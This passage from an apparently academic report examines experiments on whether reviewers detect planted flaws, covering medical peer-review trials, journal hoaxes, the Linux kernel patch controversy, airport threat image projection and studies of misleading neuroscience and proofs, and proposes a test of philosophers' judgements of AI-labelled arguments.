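The middle row starts from the average for the no-difference paper in the 2010 experiment. Real reviewers differ in skill, which would make an effect even harder to detect.

Emerson and colleagues' reviewers also found few of the planted errors, but the study still showed a clear difference. It had more reviewers, and the positive result roughly halved the number of errors they found. If Okike's reviewers would have found an average of about 0.85 errors without the famous names, and the names had cut this to 0.41, an experiment of the same size would have detected the drop about nine times in ten. Okike's result would then be fairly good evidence against an effect that large. But if they would have found only 0.3 errors without the names, the experiment would have detected a halving only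 about four times in ten. In either case, it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

With a larger sample, Okike's team could have estimated more precisely how the names affected the number of these errors that reviewers reported. Easier errors would have achieved the same with far fewer people. If each error were one that about half of reviewers catch, similar scores in both groups would have been good evidence that the names influenced verdicts without much affecting checking. A clearly lower score among those who saw the names would have meant that they reported fewer problems, most likely because they checked less. In the *BMJ* training trial, Schroter and colleagues had used major errors that reviewers caught about 29% of the time, and even that rate would leave much more room for a difference.

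The errors would need to be more serious as well as easier to find. Okike told Retraction Watch that his team made the errors subtle so that the paper would still look good, and that reviewers may have been focusing on larger issues rather than typos. Henry, in the news report *Study*, mentions numerical issues among the five errors. A reviewer can leave a trivial wrong number out of her report and recommend publication without deferring to anybody. She is much less likely to do so if the error undermines the paper's conclusion.

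In the 1998 *BMJ* experiment, reviewers found about two of eight errors whether or not they knew the authors' names. Detection was further above zero here, so an effect of names would have been easier to see. The result is some evidence that names have little effect on checking, although reviewers may respond differently to the names of past presidents of their own professional academy.

An older experiment had results more like those of the antibiotics paper. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News that his team had once sent Scandinavian reviewers the same paper either in English or in their own language. The reviewers rated the English version as stronger and more often missed its errors. Perhaps English made the work seem more distinguished, but mistakes may also be harder to spot in a second language. Translation changes the text itself, so it is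 a less clean test than adding two names.

### How the journals recruited their reviewers

Both teams used opt-out consent, meaning the journals told reviewers about the study in advance and included everyone who did not decline. Before the antibiotics experiment, the journals told reviewers that they might receive a test manuscript during the year. Reviewers could refuse to take part, since a review can take hours of a doctor's time. They did not know what the experimenters were studying or which manuscript was invented.

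Okike's team followed a similar procedure. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the study's registry entry, *Testing for the Presence of Authorship Bias in Peer Review*, records that the University of Washington's Human Subjects Review Committee approved the whole protocol, including the opt-out arrangement. The team also chose a harmless topic for the paper, which recommended a form of team training for operating theatres that reviewers could not immediately introduce at their own hospitals. After collecting the data, the team told the reviewers which paper had been the test, so that nobody would pursue the training because of invented results.

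The antibiotics paper was riskier in this respect, because a surgeon who read it could have changed her prescriptions the next day. Its relevance to a current debate made it a good test but also made it more likely to influence someone's practice.

Secrecy made Okike's experiment harder to verify too. The team decided not to register the study in advance, in case reviewers heard about it. Syfrah, another copy of the registry entry, shows that they submitted the record in April 2016, eight months after the study ended. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to confirm that the team settled on their hypotheses before seeing the data. But the team did report that the results failed to support one of their hypotheses, that reviewers would find fewer errors under famous names.

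A warning might make reviewers more suspicious of every manuscript for a year, in which case their ordinary detection rates would be even lower than these experiments suggest. Reviewers who opt out may also differ from those who stay. The 1998 *BMJ* experiment offers some reassurance about the effect of a warning, because one group did not know about the study at all and Godlee and colleagues reported no significant differences between groups in the number of errors found. Other experimenters have avoided both problems by not asking for consent, but this provoked much angrier reactions.

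### Replacing the famous name with an AI label

Experimenters could test the effect of an AI source label by giving philosophers the same argument with a broken step, telling some that an AI system wrote it and others that a philosopher did, and recording both their verdicts and whether they identify the broken step. They would need both measures, because if Okike's team had counted only the errors reviewers found, they would have concluded that the names made no difference.

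A third group should see no label, as in *Nobel and novice*. Suppose philosophers approve an argument 70% of the time when they think an AI system wrote it and 50% of the time when they think a person did. A 50% approval rate without a label would mean that the AI label made them more generous, while a 70% rate would mean that the human label made them harsher.

Philosophers should also agree to take part before they see a label. Huber and colleagues found that more people accepted an invitation to review when it named the laureate. An invitation that mentions AI might put off those who dislike AI-written philosophy, leaving a group more favorable to it. To avoid this kind of bias, Huber and colleagues sent some reviewers an anonymous invitation and showed them the name only on the manuscript. Reviewers can still drop out after they accept. In an abstract for a later Peer Review Congress,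 Huber and colleagues report that 821 reviewers accepted and 534 sent in a report.

Reviewers also have to believe the author label. In a 1990 trial, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, hiding the authors' identities succeeded for only 73% of reviewers. Philosophers familiar with AI prose may likewise doubt that a person wrote an AI system's argument, even if it is labeled as human-written. Experimenters could ask them at the end who they think wrote it.

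An AI label may push people in opposite directions, which a famous name is less likely to do. Few orthopaedic surgeons would think less of a paper because two past presidents of their academy wrote it. Some philosophers may trust a capable AI system more than an unknown colleague, while others distrust anything it writes. If half of them approve 20 percentage points more often under an AI label and half 20 points less often, the average effect is zero even though the label influences everyone. The experimenters could ask about attitudes to AI beforehand and analyse the two groups separately, though this would require more philosophers.

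Deference is also easier to excuse in medicine than in philosophy. Reviewers of a surgical study can't see whether the authors followed the procedure they describe, so the authors' reputation is relevant evidence. The inferences in a philosophical argument are on the page. A philosopher reviewing it might reasonably trust an author's summary of someone else's book, but whether the conclusion follows from the premises doesn't depend on who wrote them. If she approves an invalid step more readily under one author's name than another's, it is hard to defend her verdict as a sensible use of evidence about the author.

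The opt-out arrangement would be hard to copy. Orthopaedic reviewers already received manuscripts from their journals, so one more did not stand out. Few philosophers assess AI-written arguments in their normal work, so a request to judge one would look like an experiment. The experimenters could still get general consent to a study of philosophical judgement, withhold its exact purpose, and reveal the true authors and the planted errors afterwards.

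A philosophy version of the antibiotics experiment would vary whether the reader already accepts the paper's conclusion. It would be harder to design, because an argument for the opposite conclusion usually needs different premises, whereas Emerson and colleagues could reverse a finding by changing some data and leaving the methods section alone. Experimenters could instead give the same argument to philosophers who already accept its conclusion and to others who reject it. They could not assign those beliefs at random, so any difference in the errors found might reflect what the two groups know about the subject as well as what they want to be true.

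## Journal hoaxes, the Linux kernel and airport screening

The medical editors tested reviewers who already worked for their journals, and the orthopaedic reviewers could opt out. Other people have sent deliberately bad work to journals, and in one case to a software project, without asking anyone. Most of these hoaxes had no control items, so they are weaker evidence about whether reviewers check what they approve than their fame suggests. They also angered many of the people they tested. Airports plant images of weapons in luggage scans every day, but the staff they test know about it.

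### Four hoaxes

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published a parody in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, claiming that quantum gravity has progressive political implications. In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, he explained that he wanted to see whether the editors would print nonsense that sounded good and flattered their politics. He filled the article with mistakes that any physics student should notice, and the editors did not show it to a physicist.

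Twenty years later, *Badiou Studies*, a philosophy journal devoted to the French philosopher Alain Badiou, printed a hoax article on set theory and gender by "Benedetta Tripodi". Retraction Watch's *Philosophy journal spoofed, retracts hoax article* (2016) reports that the real authors were two philosophers, Philippe Huneman and Anouk Barberousse, who consider Badiou's reputation undeserved. The journal retracted the article, which it said had gone through peer review.

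The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger test for Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (2013). He submitted versions of one fake cancer paper to 304 open-access journals, which are free to read and usually charge authors to publish. The paper claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed cancer cell growth more at higher doses, but its own graph showed the same effect at every dose. The chemical was also dissolved in alcohol, which the untreated cells had not received, so the alcohol alone could explain the result. By the time Bohannon published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it.

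James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 papers for journals in gender studies and related fields, each built around a conclusion they considered absurd or unethical. According to their account in Areo, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), journals had accepted seven and published four of those by the time press attention ended the project. The hoaxers were still trying to publish seven more and had given up on the other six. The best-known paper drew lessons about rape culture from invented observations of dogs in parks in Portland, Oregon.

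### What an acceptance leaves open

A journal may accept a bad paper for several reasons, and the acceptance alone does not show which one applied. Submitting a matching paper without the flaws and reading the reviewers' reports would help to tell the reasons apart.

| Why the journal accepted the hoax | Acceptance of a sound twin | Reviewers' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the reasoning | About as likely | No mention of the flaw |
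| Reviewers found the flaw but judged it leniently | Somewhat more likely | The flaw, with a recommendation to publish |
| Reviewers were applying other standards, such as originality | About as likely | Mostly comments on originality |

Sokal's editors gave an explanation of the last kind. In the debate introduced by Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996), Bruce Robbins and Andrew Ross replied for *Social Text* that the article had struck them as a little hokey. They said they had asked Sokal for changes, which he resisted, and eventually printed it as a physicist's sincere attempt to engage with their field. If that is true, they never endorsed the reasoning. They did defer to Sokal by relying on his profession and good faith, but one article cannot show whether they would have treated a sociologist's nonsense the same way.

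Bohannon's figures allow a better guess because he recorded what reviewers wrote. Only 106 of the journals that reached a decision showed any sign of having reviewed the paper, and 70% of those accepted it. That leaves about 83 acceptances with no sign of review. In 16 of the roughly 74 acceptances that followed some review, editors accepted the paper even though reviewers had pointed out scientific problems. In the other 58 or so, reviewers had commented on things like layout and language but not on the science. So most of the journals that accepted the paper probably did not check its science.

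The rejections are harder to interpret. Journals turned down about 66 papers without visible review, perhaps because an editor noticed the flaws, or perhaps because the authors were unknown or the English was awkward. Bohannon had translated the text into French and back to make it read like a non-native speaker's. If he had sent some journals a version with proper control cells and an accurate graph, he would have known how many rejected the flawed paper for its flaws.

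He also sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results cannot show that open-access journals are worse. In Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), he agreed that this was a limitation and said that subscription journals take too long to reply. His results are more informative about differences among the journals he did test. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on a well-known blacklist accepted the paper, compared with 45% of those in a respected directory.

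al-Gharbi (2018), in *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax*, points out that most earlier studies of this kind had control groups and that the 2018 project did not. Lindsay and his colleagues blamed the politics of particular fields, so they needed to send comparably bad papers to journals in other fields. They also needed papers with equally weak reasoning but unwelcome conclusions. Without either, their seven acceptances might reflect political bias in those fields or the ordinary weakness of peer review, which medical reviewers had displayed in a field with quite different politics.

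The project did contain an accidental comparison, because the hoaxers' first papers were cruder and failed. The hoaxers concluded that good journals in these fields would not publish obvious hoaxes. The reviewers were therefore distinguishing between papers on some basis. But the later papers were better written, drew on more of the literature and incorporated reviewers' advice, so nobody can tell which change made the difference. Lagerspetz (2020), in *“The Grievance Studies Affair” Project*, argues that by following this advice the hoaxers learned to write acceptable articles, and that the distinction between hoax and serious paper became less clear.

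It is also unclear what some of the planted flaws were. The hoaxers said that the dog park paper proposed training men like dogs, but Geoff Cole (2023) found in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* that the text describes the training as purely metaphorical. Another paper, which the hoaxers summarised as putting white students in chains, invited volunteers to wear light chains. Reviewers can't detect a flaw that exists only in a later description of the paper. Other flaws were in the papers themselves, such as the claim by the dog park paper's invented author to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs, which no reviewer seems to have questioned.

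### The hoaxers' defence

Sokal called his experiment uncontrolled from the start. He argued that his sources were real and his quotations accurate, and that editors should judge an argument regardless of whether its author believes it. He chose parody because he thought his targets ignored outside criticism. Huneman and Barberousse said their article was too similar to ordinary writing about Badiou for its acceptance to be a fluke. Lindsay and his colleagues thought their reviewers' comments were more revealing than the acceptances, because reviewers often asked them to make a paper more political rather than more rigorous.

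These replies are partly convincing. A single acceptance refutes the claim that a journal never prints nonsense, and seven are unlikely to be bad luck. The reviewers' comments are evidence of what they value, although the hoaxers chose which ones to quote. But none of this gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

The reply about *Badiou Studies* suggests a better experiment. If the hoax resembled genuine articles so closely, the hoaxers could have mixed it with several of them and asked specialists to pick out the one written as nonsense. Success would have shown that specialists could tell the difference and that the fault lay with the journal's procedures. The journal blamed time-pressured staff and the experimental nature of the issue.

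### Resubmitting published articles

Peters and Ceci (1982) tested reviewers with work that had already passed review. They took one article from each of 12 respected journals, all by psychologists at prestigious American departments, and replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They then resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

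Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article, so three of the 12 were detected. The other nine went through review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 referees advised against publication, often because of what they called serious methodological flaws.

Known-good items, unlike hoaxes, can measure the false alarm rate, which is how often reviewers reject publishable work. Here they rejected eight of nine previously accepted articles. But the journals normally rejected about 80% of all submissions. If reviewers could not recognise publishable work and rejected papers at that rate, they would turn down at least eight of nine about 44% of the time. The result is therefore what one would expect if earlier acceptance gave an article no advantage. With only nine articles, however, the true acceptance rate for such articles could plausibly be anywhere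 from under 1% to 48%.

Reviewers may favour famous institutions, as many readers concluded from the experiment, but Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under prestigious names, so they could not separate the effect of the new names from ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Some of the "serious methodological flaws" may also have been real ones that the original reviewers overlooked, since publication does not prove that an article is sound. A control item needs better evidence of its quality than one earlier approval, particularly when the test is meant to measure how reliable approvals are.

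### Testing people who have not agreed

In December 2018 the ethics board at Portland State University, where Boghossian taught, told him that he should have sought its approval for the hoax papers. Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019) reports that the board counted the journals' editors and reviewers as human subjects. According to University Affairs' *Even an academic hoax needs ethics approval*, Sokal suggested that the university would become a laughing stock if it found that the hoax was research on human subjects.

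Much depends on whether a hoax is research or satire. Lindsay and his colleagues had described their project as a study with methods and results, and they thanked the board, with some irony, for officially recognising it as research. It is difficult to claim both the authority of an experiment and the freedom of satire for the same work. Journalists such as Bohannon do investigate people without consent or ethics board review, but their deception can still do harm.

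The usual argument for deception is that people who know about a test behave differently, and that those who most need testing are least likely to agree to it. But reviewers are mostly unpaid, and a hoax wastes their time and may then humiliate them in public. It can also hurt people who were not involved. Bohannon gave his fake papers invented African authors so that editors would be less suspicious when they found no trace of them online. Malcolm Lader, whose journal had accepted one, told him that research in disadvantaged countries depends on trust and that the hoax had damaged it. An editor fooled this way may well be slower to trust other unknown authors from African countries.

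The angriest reaction came from programmers. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent a few changes to the volunteers and professionals who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used worldwide. The changes looked like repairs but would have introduced weaknesses. The researchers wanted to show that a malicious contributor could get such changes approved. They did not ask the maintainers' permission and did not at first recognise that they were doing research on people.

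All four reviewers at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, recommended the resulting paper, which put it in the top 5% of submissions (Corbet, 2021, *An IEEE statement on the UMN paper*). Wu and Lu withdrew it after the kernel developers protested. The programme committee issued a statement setting out changes to how the conference would handle ethics (IEEE S&P, 2021).

By then the kernel developers had stopped trusting anything from the university. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, asked colleagues to refuse its contributions and re-examine the old ones. Sharma, in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*, reports that more than 80 developers reviewed over 150 contributions from several years. Most had nothing to do with the experiment, but because the researchers had disguised sabotage as help, developers could not tell an honest mistake from another test. In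 a University of Minnesota statement (2021), the team apologised for the extra work and called the project inappropriately designed.

The experiment produced very little evidence. A handful of changes is too few to estimate a detection rate, and TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that none of the deliberately flawed code reached the main version of the kernel. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling individual maintainers, as companies do when they hire people to attack their own computer systems. That would not have given every maintainer a choice, but someone responsible for them could have weighed the risks and stopped the test.

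### A workshop that warned its reviewers

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) handled consent differently when they tested The AI Scientist-v2, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. With the organisers' agreement, they submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The workshop told reviewers that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and let them opt out. The team had arranged to withdraw any paper that was accepted. One received an average score of 6.33, in roughly the top 45% of submissions, and would have been accepted if a person had written it.

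The warning may have made reviewers stricter or more curious than usual, so the score is an uncertain guide to how the paper would have done without it. The score is better evidence of how the paper compared with human submissions, because the same reviewers judged both under the same warning. The human submissions were only a rough control, since nobody had matched them to the AI papers in topic or difficulty.

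Yamada and colleagues planted no errors, but when they read the successful paper themselves, they found problems beyond those the reviewers had raised, including inaccurate figure captions and a possible overlap in the data. The reviewers had given it a good score without reporting these faults, as reviewers often do with papers written by humans. A philosophy experiment could copy this consent procedure, but it would have to warn people about deliberate flaws as well as AI authorship. A warning about flaws is more likely than one about AI authorship to change how carefully they read.

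### False threats in real luggage

Airport security screeners work under a permanent warning of this kind, because they know that false threats will appear but not when. A system called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees something suspicious presses a button, and a message on the screen tells her if the threat was projected. If she lets a bag with a projected threat through, a message shows her what she missed.

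Managers get a detection rate for each screener from her ordinary work, and nobody has to carry a weapon through an airport. The bags without a projected threat serve as rough controls. So few of them contain real prohibited items that a screener who flags a large share of all bags is clearly raising false alarms. She also has less reason to feel deceived than the Linux maintainers did, because the tests are part of her job and she learns about each one within seconds.

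Projected threats also make a screener's job less monotonous. Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner as tools became rarer.

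When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last response, most of the extra misses of rare targets disappeared, which suggests that people had been pressing "no tool" out of habit and noticing their mistake a moment too late. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct themselves. Using images of luggage, Wolfe and colleagues had shown in 2007 that rarity mainly made people less willing to report a target (a higher criterion) and left their ability to distinguish targets from other items (sensitivity) much the same.

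In 2013, Wolfe and colleagues reported that 125 newly trained American airport officers, like amateurs, missed more threats when threats were rare. After a short run of bags in which half contained threats and the officers received feedback on every answer, their detection improved for a while when threats became rare again.

### What rarity does to an approval

A stricter criterion need not be laziness. Suppose a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers a missed flaw exactly as bad as a false alarm. Signal detection theory gives her best threshold:

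c = ln(share of sound texts ÷ share of flawed texts) ÷ d′

The rarer flaws are, the stronger a reviewer's suspicion should be before she rejects anything. The table shows the result for an invented reviewer with a d′ of 2, who is fairly good at telling flawed arguments from sound ones. The last column is the approval ratio from the beginning of the report.

| Share of arguments that are flawed | Flaws missed | False alarms | Weight of an approval |
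|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 10% | 54% | 2% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.05% | 1.1 |

Her skill is the same in every row, yet her approval goes from good evidence to almost none. The volunteers in 2005 changed their behaviour much less, as would a reviewer who thinks it worse to miss a flaw than to raise a false alarm. But if experimenters tell philosophers that half of the arguments are broken, the philosophers will probably still reject more readily than in ordinary reading, and the experiment will overstate how much their everyday approvals are worth.

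It is unclear how far the laboratory result applies to philosophy. Volunteers looked at each image for seconds and learned from hundreds of examples how rare the targets were. A philosopher may spend an hour on each of six arguments and receive no feedback, so what she has been told and what she expects of AI-written work may matter more than the true proportion of flawed arguments.

Making flaws rare would bring the test closer to normal reading, but it would require many more participants. Estimating a detection rate to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 readings of flawed arguments. If half of the arguments are flawed and each philosopher reads six, about 34 philosophers are enough. If one argument in 50 is flawed, the experiment needs more than 800 philosophers, most of whom will never see a flaw. Not telling readers about the flaws would avoid putting them on their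 guard, but it would repeat what went wrong in the Linux experiment, and philosophy is a small enough profession that everyone would hear about it.

Experimenters can accept some extra vigilance if they mainly want to compare groups. Suppose one group of philosophers reads arguments labelled as AI-written and another reads arguments labelled as human-written, with the same warning and the same proportion of flaws. A difference between their detection rates is still informative, even if both rates are higher than usual. Finding no difference is less reassuring, because the warning may have made people check arguments they would otherwise have trusted.

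## Good and bad arguments in matched pairs: neuroscience explanations and mathematical proofs

Almost none of the experiments on whole papers included a sound version of the flawed text. Including one is much easier when the argument is short. Psychologists have written good and bad versions of explanations a few sentences long, then added the same irrelevant material to both. Researchers in mathematics education have asked mathematicians to judge proofs of about ten lines, some with clear mistakes and some without.

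### Neuroscience that explains nothing

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 findings from psychology on a scale from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying). One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. For example, someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80% of people know it, when only 50% do.

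Each finding had a good explanation, which gave a reason for it, and a bad one, which was circular and only restated it. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people struggle to take someone else's point of view, so they project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. Each explanation also had a version that mentioned brain scans and linked the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. This addition improved neither explanation, because knowing where in the brain something happens does not explain why people misjudge what others know.

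The first group of readers was 81 novices. Their average ratings were:

| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| **Good explanation** | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **Circular explanation** | −0.73 | 0.16 |
| **Difference** | 1.59 | 0.74 |

The novices rated good explanations higher than circular ones, but adding neuroscience more than halved the difference. It raised the ratings of the circular explanations and hardly affected those of the good ones.

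The second group, 22 students on a cognitive neuroscience course, also rated circular explanations higher if those explanations mentioned the brain. The 48 neuroscience experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying with irrelevant neuroscience than without it.

The experts' results are encouraging for anyone who relies on expert approval, but these readers were experts in the field the irrelevant material came from. A moral philosopher may know a moral question well and still be a novice in the neuroscience or decision theory used to pad an argument about it.

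### Attraction or confusion

*Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) found the same attraction in tests of 385 college students. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild effect. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they judged how convincing something was. Endorsing an argument is closer to finding it convincing than to finding it satisfying, so satisfaction ratings may exaggerate how much such padding would sway philosophers.

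It is less clear whether the neuroscience makes people worse at telling good explanations from bad, as it seemed to do with the 2008 novices, or just makes them rate both higher. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, used four of the original findings. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, and explanations with neuroscience scored 0.23 points higher than those without. The statistical model that best fitted the ratings included no extra benefit from neuroscience for bad explanations. Väth and colleagues tested 430 people online with all 18 findings and did not find a significant extra benefit either.

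In their second experiment, Weisberg and colleagues showed people a good and a bad explanation of the same finding side by side and asked which was more satisfying, or whether they were equally satisfying. People picked the good one 63.5% of the time when neither explanation contained neuroscience, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did.

People did at least as well when both explanations contained neuroscience as when neither did, which is evidence against the idea that neuroscience dulls judgement. They did worse only when the bad explanation alone contained it. A simple attraction to neuroscience would produce this pattern, because it cancels out when both explanations have it. But comparing two explanations side by side also makes it easy to ignore what they share, so neuroscience could still confuse someone reading a single explanation.

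In signal detection theory, a cue that makes readers more generous to every argument shifts their criterion, while a cue that hides flaws lowers their sensitivity. Either would make their approval weaker evidence that an argument is sound. Readers could offset a shifted criterion by being stricter. If their sensitivity had dropped, being stricter would make them reject more sound arguments without making them any better at telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

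To separate these effects, experimenters have to vary soundness and the cue independently, so that each argument exists in four versions: sound and broken, each with and without the cue. Comparing only polished, broken arguments by an AI system with plain, sound ones by people would be like testing only the pairs where the bad explanation contained neuroscience. A poor score could mean that philosophers cannot recognise the broken step, or that they recognise it but like the polished prose enough to make up for it.

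### What makes the neuroscience attractive

An early theory was that pictures of brains impress people, since McCabe and Castel (2008) had found that a brain image made the accompanying text more credible. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated that work in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the estimated effect was close to zero.

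Length explains part of the appeal of neuroscience explanations. In the 2008 experiments, the explanations with neuroscience were always longer than those without it. When Weisberg and colleagues varied length separately in 2015, long explanations scored 0.22 points higher than short ones, but neuroscience also raised scores independently of length. Technical vocabulary seems to matter less, because plain references to "brain scans" raised scores as much as terms like "fMRI" and "parietal lobe".

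Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, proposed that people like any explanation that refers to smaller parts or more basic processes, whether or not the reference helps explain anything. They wrote explanations in six sciences and added irrelevant material from the next more basic science. For instance, some readers saw an explanation of why male anole lizards bob their heads more when another male is nearby, with a remark about testosterone added.

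Such additions raised ratings from 1.04 to 1.26 overall. Within individual sciences, the effect was clear only in psychology and borderline in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. Ratings went down in social science, where the added material was psychology, and this result fits the theory poorly.

Prestige is a rival explanation. Participants considered neuroscience more rigorous, difficult and prestigious than any of the other sciences, and placed psychology above only social science, which could explain why adding psychology did not help. But prestige alone would not explain why adding biology to neuroscience appeared to raise ratings. Because the cause is still unsettled, a philosophy experiment that varies how polished an argument is should at least keep its length constant. Hopkins and colleagues kept the four versions of each explanation within four words of one another.

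### How much expertise helps

Väth and colleagues divided their participants into six levels of expertise, from people without a high school diploma to researchers in neuroscience and related fields. The irrelevant neuroscience mainly raised the ratings given by participants with less expertise. But the experts were not significantly better than the other participants at separating good explanations from bad, and some gave bad explanations two or three points out of three. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or more in a relevant field, and each person rated at most four explanations, so the study could have missed a real advantage among experts.

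Another study suggests that experts distinguish good explanations from bad ones better than non-experts do. For *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor recruited 580 people with graduate training in six sciences or in philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts gave good explanations an average rating of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, compared with about 0.7 for the students and online workers in the same team's experiment on six sciences.

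Although the two sets of ratings differ by 1.2 standard deviations on average, they overlap a good deal. The experts' ratings of the bad explanations varied so much that many must have been positive, even though these explanations explained nothing.

### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science in mid-career and suspected that researchers in his new fields were too impressed by equations. For *The nonsense math effect* (2012), he recruited 200 people online, all with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They rated the abstracts of two published papers on a scale from 0 to 100. One paper was about food sharing among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applicants.

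Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two abstracts, chosen at random, presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects" with an equation adapted from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else the symbols could stand for.

Readers rated an abstract 4.7 points higher on average when it included the equation. Those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and those with degrees in other fields, such as education, rated it 13.9 points higher. Readers with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, which could be due to chance. The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

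Many readers therefore treated nonsensical technical material as a sign of quality. Lack of mathematical training is the obvious explanation, but Eriksson did not test it, and people in different fields also differ in other ways. Most of the readers had a master's degree rather than a doctorate, so they were not typical journal reviewers.

The readers also have a partial excuse. An abstract leaves out most of a paper, so they may have assumed that the full text explained the equation. If so, they were deferring to the authors about something they couldn't check. A philosopher who has the complete argument can ask what each symbol means, if she knows enough to recognise a bad answer.

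The experiment varied only whether an abstract included the equation. Both abstracts came from well-cited papers in good journals, and neither had a flawed version, so the results show how the equation swayed readers but not whether it would have hidden a mistake. The differences between fields are still a warning to anyone testing philosophers. An argument about consciousness might depend on a theorem that only some readers can follow, and averaging all their results would hide that difference. Experimenters could ask philosophers which technical parts they understood and analyze the results separately by their answers.

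### Mathematicians judging short proofs

A mathematical proof should be among the easiest arguments for an expert to check, because the reader needs no data and little trust in the author. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave six short purported proofs to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates, and tracked their eye movements as they decided whether each proof was valid.

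| Proof | Main feature | Mathematicians who accepted it | Undergraduates who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Several clear errors | 0 of 12 | 9 of 18 |
| **2** | A genuine proof, untidily written | 7 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| **3** | Leaves out the reason for its main step | 5 of 12 | 4 of 18 |
| **4** | Assumes what it should prove | 0 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
| **5** | Relies on unstated facts about the number *e* | 6 of 12 | 11 of 18 |
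| **6** | One false statement | 0 of 12 | 8 of 18 |

Every mathematician rejected all three proofs that contained clear mistakes, while the undergraduates accepted them about half of the time. The mathematicians did far better than the medical reviewers, who reported around a third of the major errors in a manuscript, but the mathematicians' task was much easier because the proofs were short and they only had to judge whether each one was valid. Inglis and Alcock told them that students had written the first four proofs, which would make any lecturer look for mistakes. Not all of the mathematicians gave reasons, so some may have rejected a proof without finding its mistake.

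The sixth proof contains a nearly ideal planted error. The proof is meant to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. In one line, it relies on the false claim that every number with this remainder has a prime factor with the same remainder. Nine leaves a remainder of 1, but its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3. The rest follows correctly, so readers who accept that line have no other reason to object. The theorem is also true, so they can't find the mistake by doubting the conclusion, and people tend to be less critical of arguments for things they already believe.

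The mathematicians took about as long as the undergraduates but moved their eyes between lines roughly 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. In the sixth proof, some lines needed a reason that the proof did not give. The mathematicians made an average of 14.9 more of these back-and-forth movements there than elsewhere, compared with 5.0 more for the undergraduates. The mathematicians were probably trying to work out why each line followed from the one before.

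Such movements are evidence of effort, but a reader can look back at a line and still accept a bad inference. An experiment on philosophers could record these movements along with verdicts on planted errors, to learn whether those who missed an error had looked back at the faulty step.

### When mathematicians check and when they trust

Keith Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians judge proofs and interviewed them about their reasoning. When a step had no stated reason, they sometimes tried a few examples or accepted an informal argument instead of constructing a full justification. This is often sensible, but it can fail. The false line in the sixth proof holds for 5, 13 and 17, so someone who tested only those numbers would not find the error.

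Several of the mathematicians also told Weber that they skim a proof before reading it in detail, but Inglis and Alcock found no more sign of this habit in 2012 than in their later study of ten mathematicians.

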